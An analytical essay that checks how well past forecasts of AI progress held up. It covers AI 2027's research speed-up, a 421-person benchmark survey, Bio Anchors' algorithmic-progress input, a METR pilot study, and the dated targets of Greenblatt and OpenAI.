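The blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall grade was based mainly on measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group's own estimate put the research speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and the rest of the scenario depends on this speed-up.

Much of the shortfall came from the AI Futures Project lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. It did so partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed developers down. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to its old estimate for the beginning of that year.

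Revising the starting value can change a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and predicts 1.4 a year later. New evidence then shows that the true starting value was 1.0 and that the value is now 1.2. The forecast was exactly right about the gain of 0.2, but a grader who measures from the forecaster's original estimate of 1.2 would find no progress.

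The grade changed sharply again in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues had inferred an AI speed-up of 1.7 from METR's assessment, and they placed it five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of the year covers only software research. If growing compute provides between a third and a half of ordinary progress, that figure is equivalent to an overall speed-up of 1.45 to 1.6, which is less than 1.7.

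Some of the shift from far behind the scenario to ahead of it is probably real, because AI improved a great deal during 2026. Some of it arose because the evidence on the speed-up changed, from a trial with early-2025 tools and a survey of Anthropic's staff in February to the growth of an index at one company in November. The estimate is also uncertain enough to fit either verdict. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast, and attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI gives a factor of about 1.2, which is behind the scenario.

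A central trajectory at the scenario's speed would reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If today's best public models are at about 5.4 hours, as the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons implies, they are four and a half doublings short of that, which would take 16 months at the latest rate. So progress is over a year behind the scenario on the length of tasks AI can do, and possibly five months ahead of it on how much AI speeds up research. If both measurements are roughly right, AI became useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed.

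The group followed the evidence in moving its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Part of the change in April came from Kokotajlo's estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, which Kokotajlo and colleagues report fell from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

The group's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 drew partly on simple extrapolations. These gave dates ranging from July 2027, based on research taste, to mid-2028, based on staff reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

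These forecasts can be tested soon, but the Superhuman AI Researcher may be hard to score. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone will have to judge which option it would have chosen.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest is a broader test with fixed questions. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column of the table below shows the actual gain divided by the gain in the median forecast.

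| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

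Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated cyber ability partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench, expecting them to climb quickly towards the maximum as scores on other benchmarks had. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why SWE-bench scores didn't.

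The SWE-bench result also depends on the starting value. The organisers updated it from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, to include OpenAI's o3 model. Measured from 55%, the actual gain was 0.8 times the forecast gain, compared with 0.6 times when measured from 71.7%.

Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three related forecasts are too few to show a lack of skill. Forecasts for a fourth area, persuasion, cannot be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

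The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, and the result was \$30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated baseline of \$4.7 billion. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, but even from a better baseline of about \$6.4 billion, that would have given only \$19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

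People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. A good record on these short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone's long-range dates are right. People who predict the same scores can still disagree about how much more AI must improve before it can do AI research.

### One wrong number in Bio Anchors

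We can check the inputs to long-range forecasts before their dates arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, then calculated when developers could afford it. The median was in the early 2050s. Davidson's 2023 model, which added automated research, gave 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and 2040 according to the AI Futures Project.

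Astral Codex Ten compares their inputs with Epoch AI's later data, using an analysis by John Crox. Both forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper, but left out the growing length of training runs. Their most serious error was assuming that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual factor was 3.

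That input accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and its effect compounds every year. Effective compute takes almost 22 years to increase by twelve orders of magnitude if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

Cotra had based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra then lowered the estimate, expecting slower progress on a task that nobody could yet optimise directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system. Cotra had acknowledged that this was the least researched of the forecast's inputs.

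With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten says this partly vindicates the method, and it does show that the model's structure didn't cause the late date. But 2030 hasn't arrived, so the corrected model matches only other current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using a wide range for algorithmic progress alone would have made an early date look much less surprising.

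### A question that is still open

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, to estimate the probability of a rapid acceleration. The acceleration was defined as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean progress at three times the earlier speed.

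The median expert gave the event a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If it happens, their Brier scores will be 0.64 and 0.85 respectively, and if it doesn't, 0.04 and 0.006. The last two-year period that counts begins around the start of 2027. If progress in its first year is twice the 2018–2024 rate, progress in the second would have to be four times that rate for the period to qualify. So a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic wouldn't be enough, even if it covered the whole industry.

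Participants also said what results would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Both groups said that AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would barely change their forecasts, because many already expected this by 2027. The best score had passed the human baseline by the end of 2025, so anyone who changed their forecast because of it was reacting to a result these participants had mostly allowed for.

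The question will be difficult to settle, however, because a hypothetical panel of experts must judge the relative economic value of models that differ enormously in ability. METR also found signs that participants had understood some terms differently, and it treats the results as only suggestive because the study was so small.

### Greenblatt's speed-up and OpenAI's intern

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published estimates that erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat but not dramatically faster than the historical rate.

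According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic estimated in September that the factor was at least 1.5, and Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that it was 1.7. METR's factor of about 2 isn't directly comparable because it includes causes other than AI.

A factor of 1.7 requires more than twice as much research labour as a factor of 1.3. By Cotra's method, with compute providing half of ordinary progress, the lower factor requires 2.6 times as much labour as ordinary progress does, and the higher one 5.8 times as much. Greenblatt had started from a modest estimate, given in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, that AI was making research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026.

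Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the public evidence can't rule it out, since a cautious reading of METR's figures gives a factor of about 1.2.

Greenblatt describes a clearer forecasting mistake of his own in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The ratio seemed to be around 20, and possibly well over 100.

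OpenAI's targets are harder to score. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). The dates are precise, but "plausible" could mean 20% or 70%, and "intern" doesn't specify what the system must be able to do.

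When OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, its definition of an intern included being able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI was clearly doing much more of the work at OpenAI than it had a year before. But the company set the target, chose the evidence and judged the result itself, so we can learn little from its success about how accurate its forecasts are.

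Descriptions of OpenAI's 2028 target already differ. In 2025 The Decoder described it as a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects, while OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". One system might fit both descriptions, but one that needs frequent supervision would fit only OpenAI's.

Outsiders can sometimes clarify a vague forecast before its deadline. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise version that could be proven false. It also describes the intermediate progress the prediction would require and explains why the prediction probably won't come true.

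### Errors that recur

Forecasters have often been wrong about where things stood when they made their forecasts. The AI Futures Project started with too high an estimate of how much AI was helping with research, and AI Digest's survey used outdated figures for revenue and SWE-bench. Such errors matter more for forecasts of research automation than for forecasts of benchmark scores, because there is no agreed measure of how much AI helps with research.

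Forecasters' largest errors about the pace of AI progress were mostly underestimates. They underestimated algorithmic progress, cyber ability, revenue and probably the research speed-up of 2026. These forecasters took fast progress seriously, and the survey's respondents were probably more optimistic about it than almost anyone else. The main overestimates were of SWE-bench scores, in both AI 2027 and the survey, and of the overall pace of progress in 2025, in AI 2027.

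These forecasts have also given ranges that were too narrow. Bio Anchors assigned a probability of under 10% to dates that are now typical forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model assigned under 4% to the speed-up its makers inferred three months later. If that speed-up is real, a forecast of 4% has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Widening a forecast's range is usually safer than moving the whole forecast after each surprise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, after a run of strong results, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction.
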